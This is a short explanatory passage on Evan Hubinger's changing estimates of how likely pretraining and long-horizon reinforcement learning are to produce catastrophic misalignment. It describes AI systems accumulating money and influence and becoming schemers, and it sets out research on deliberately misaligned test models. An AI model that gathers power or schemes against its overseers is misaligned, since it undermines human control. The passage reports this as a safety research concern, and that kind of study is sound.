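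Hubinger later put more weight on the kind of training. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 20 to 25 percent chance that reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks would. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, puts the pretraining estimate at 1 to 5 percent. Hubinger still worried more about reinforcement learning on long tasks, because running a business for years, for example, rewards gathering money and influence whatever the final goal is. Hubinger proposes studying this with deliberately misaligned models, so that researchers know the right answer when they test a detection method. The mazes and video games used so far are much too short to show whether such training produces a schemer.
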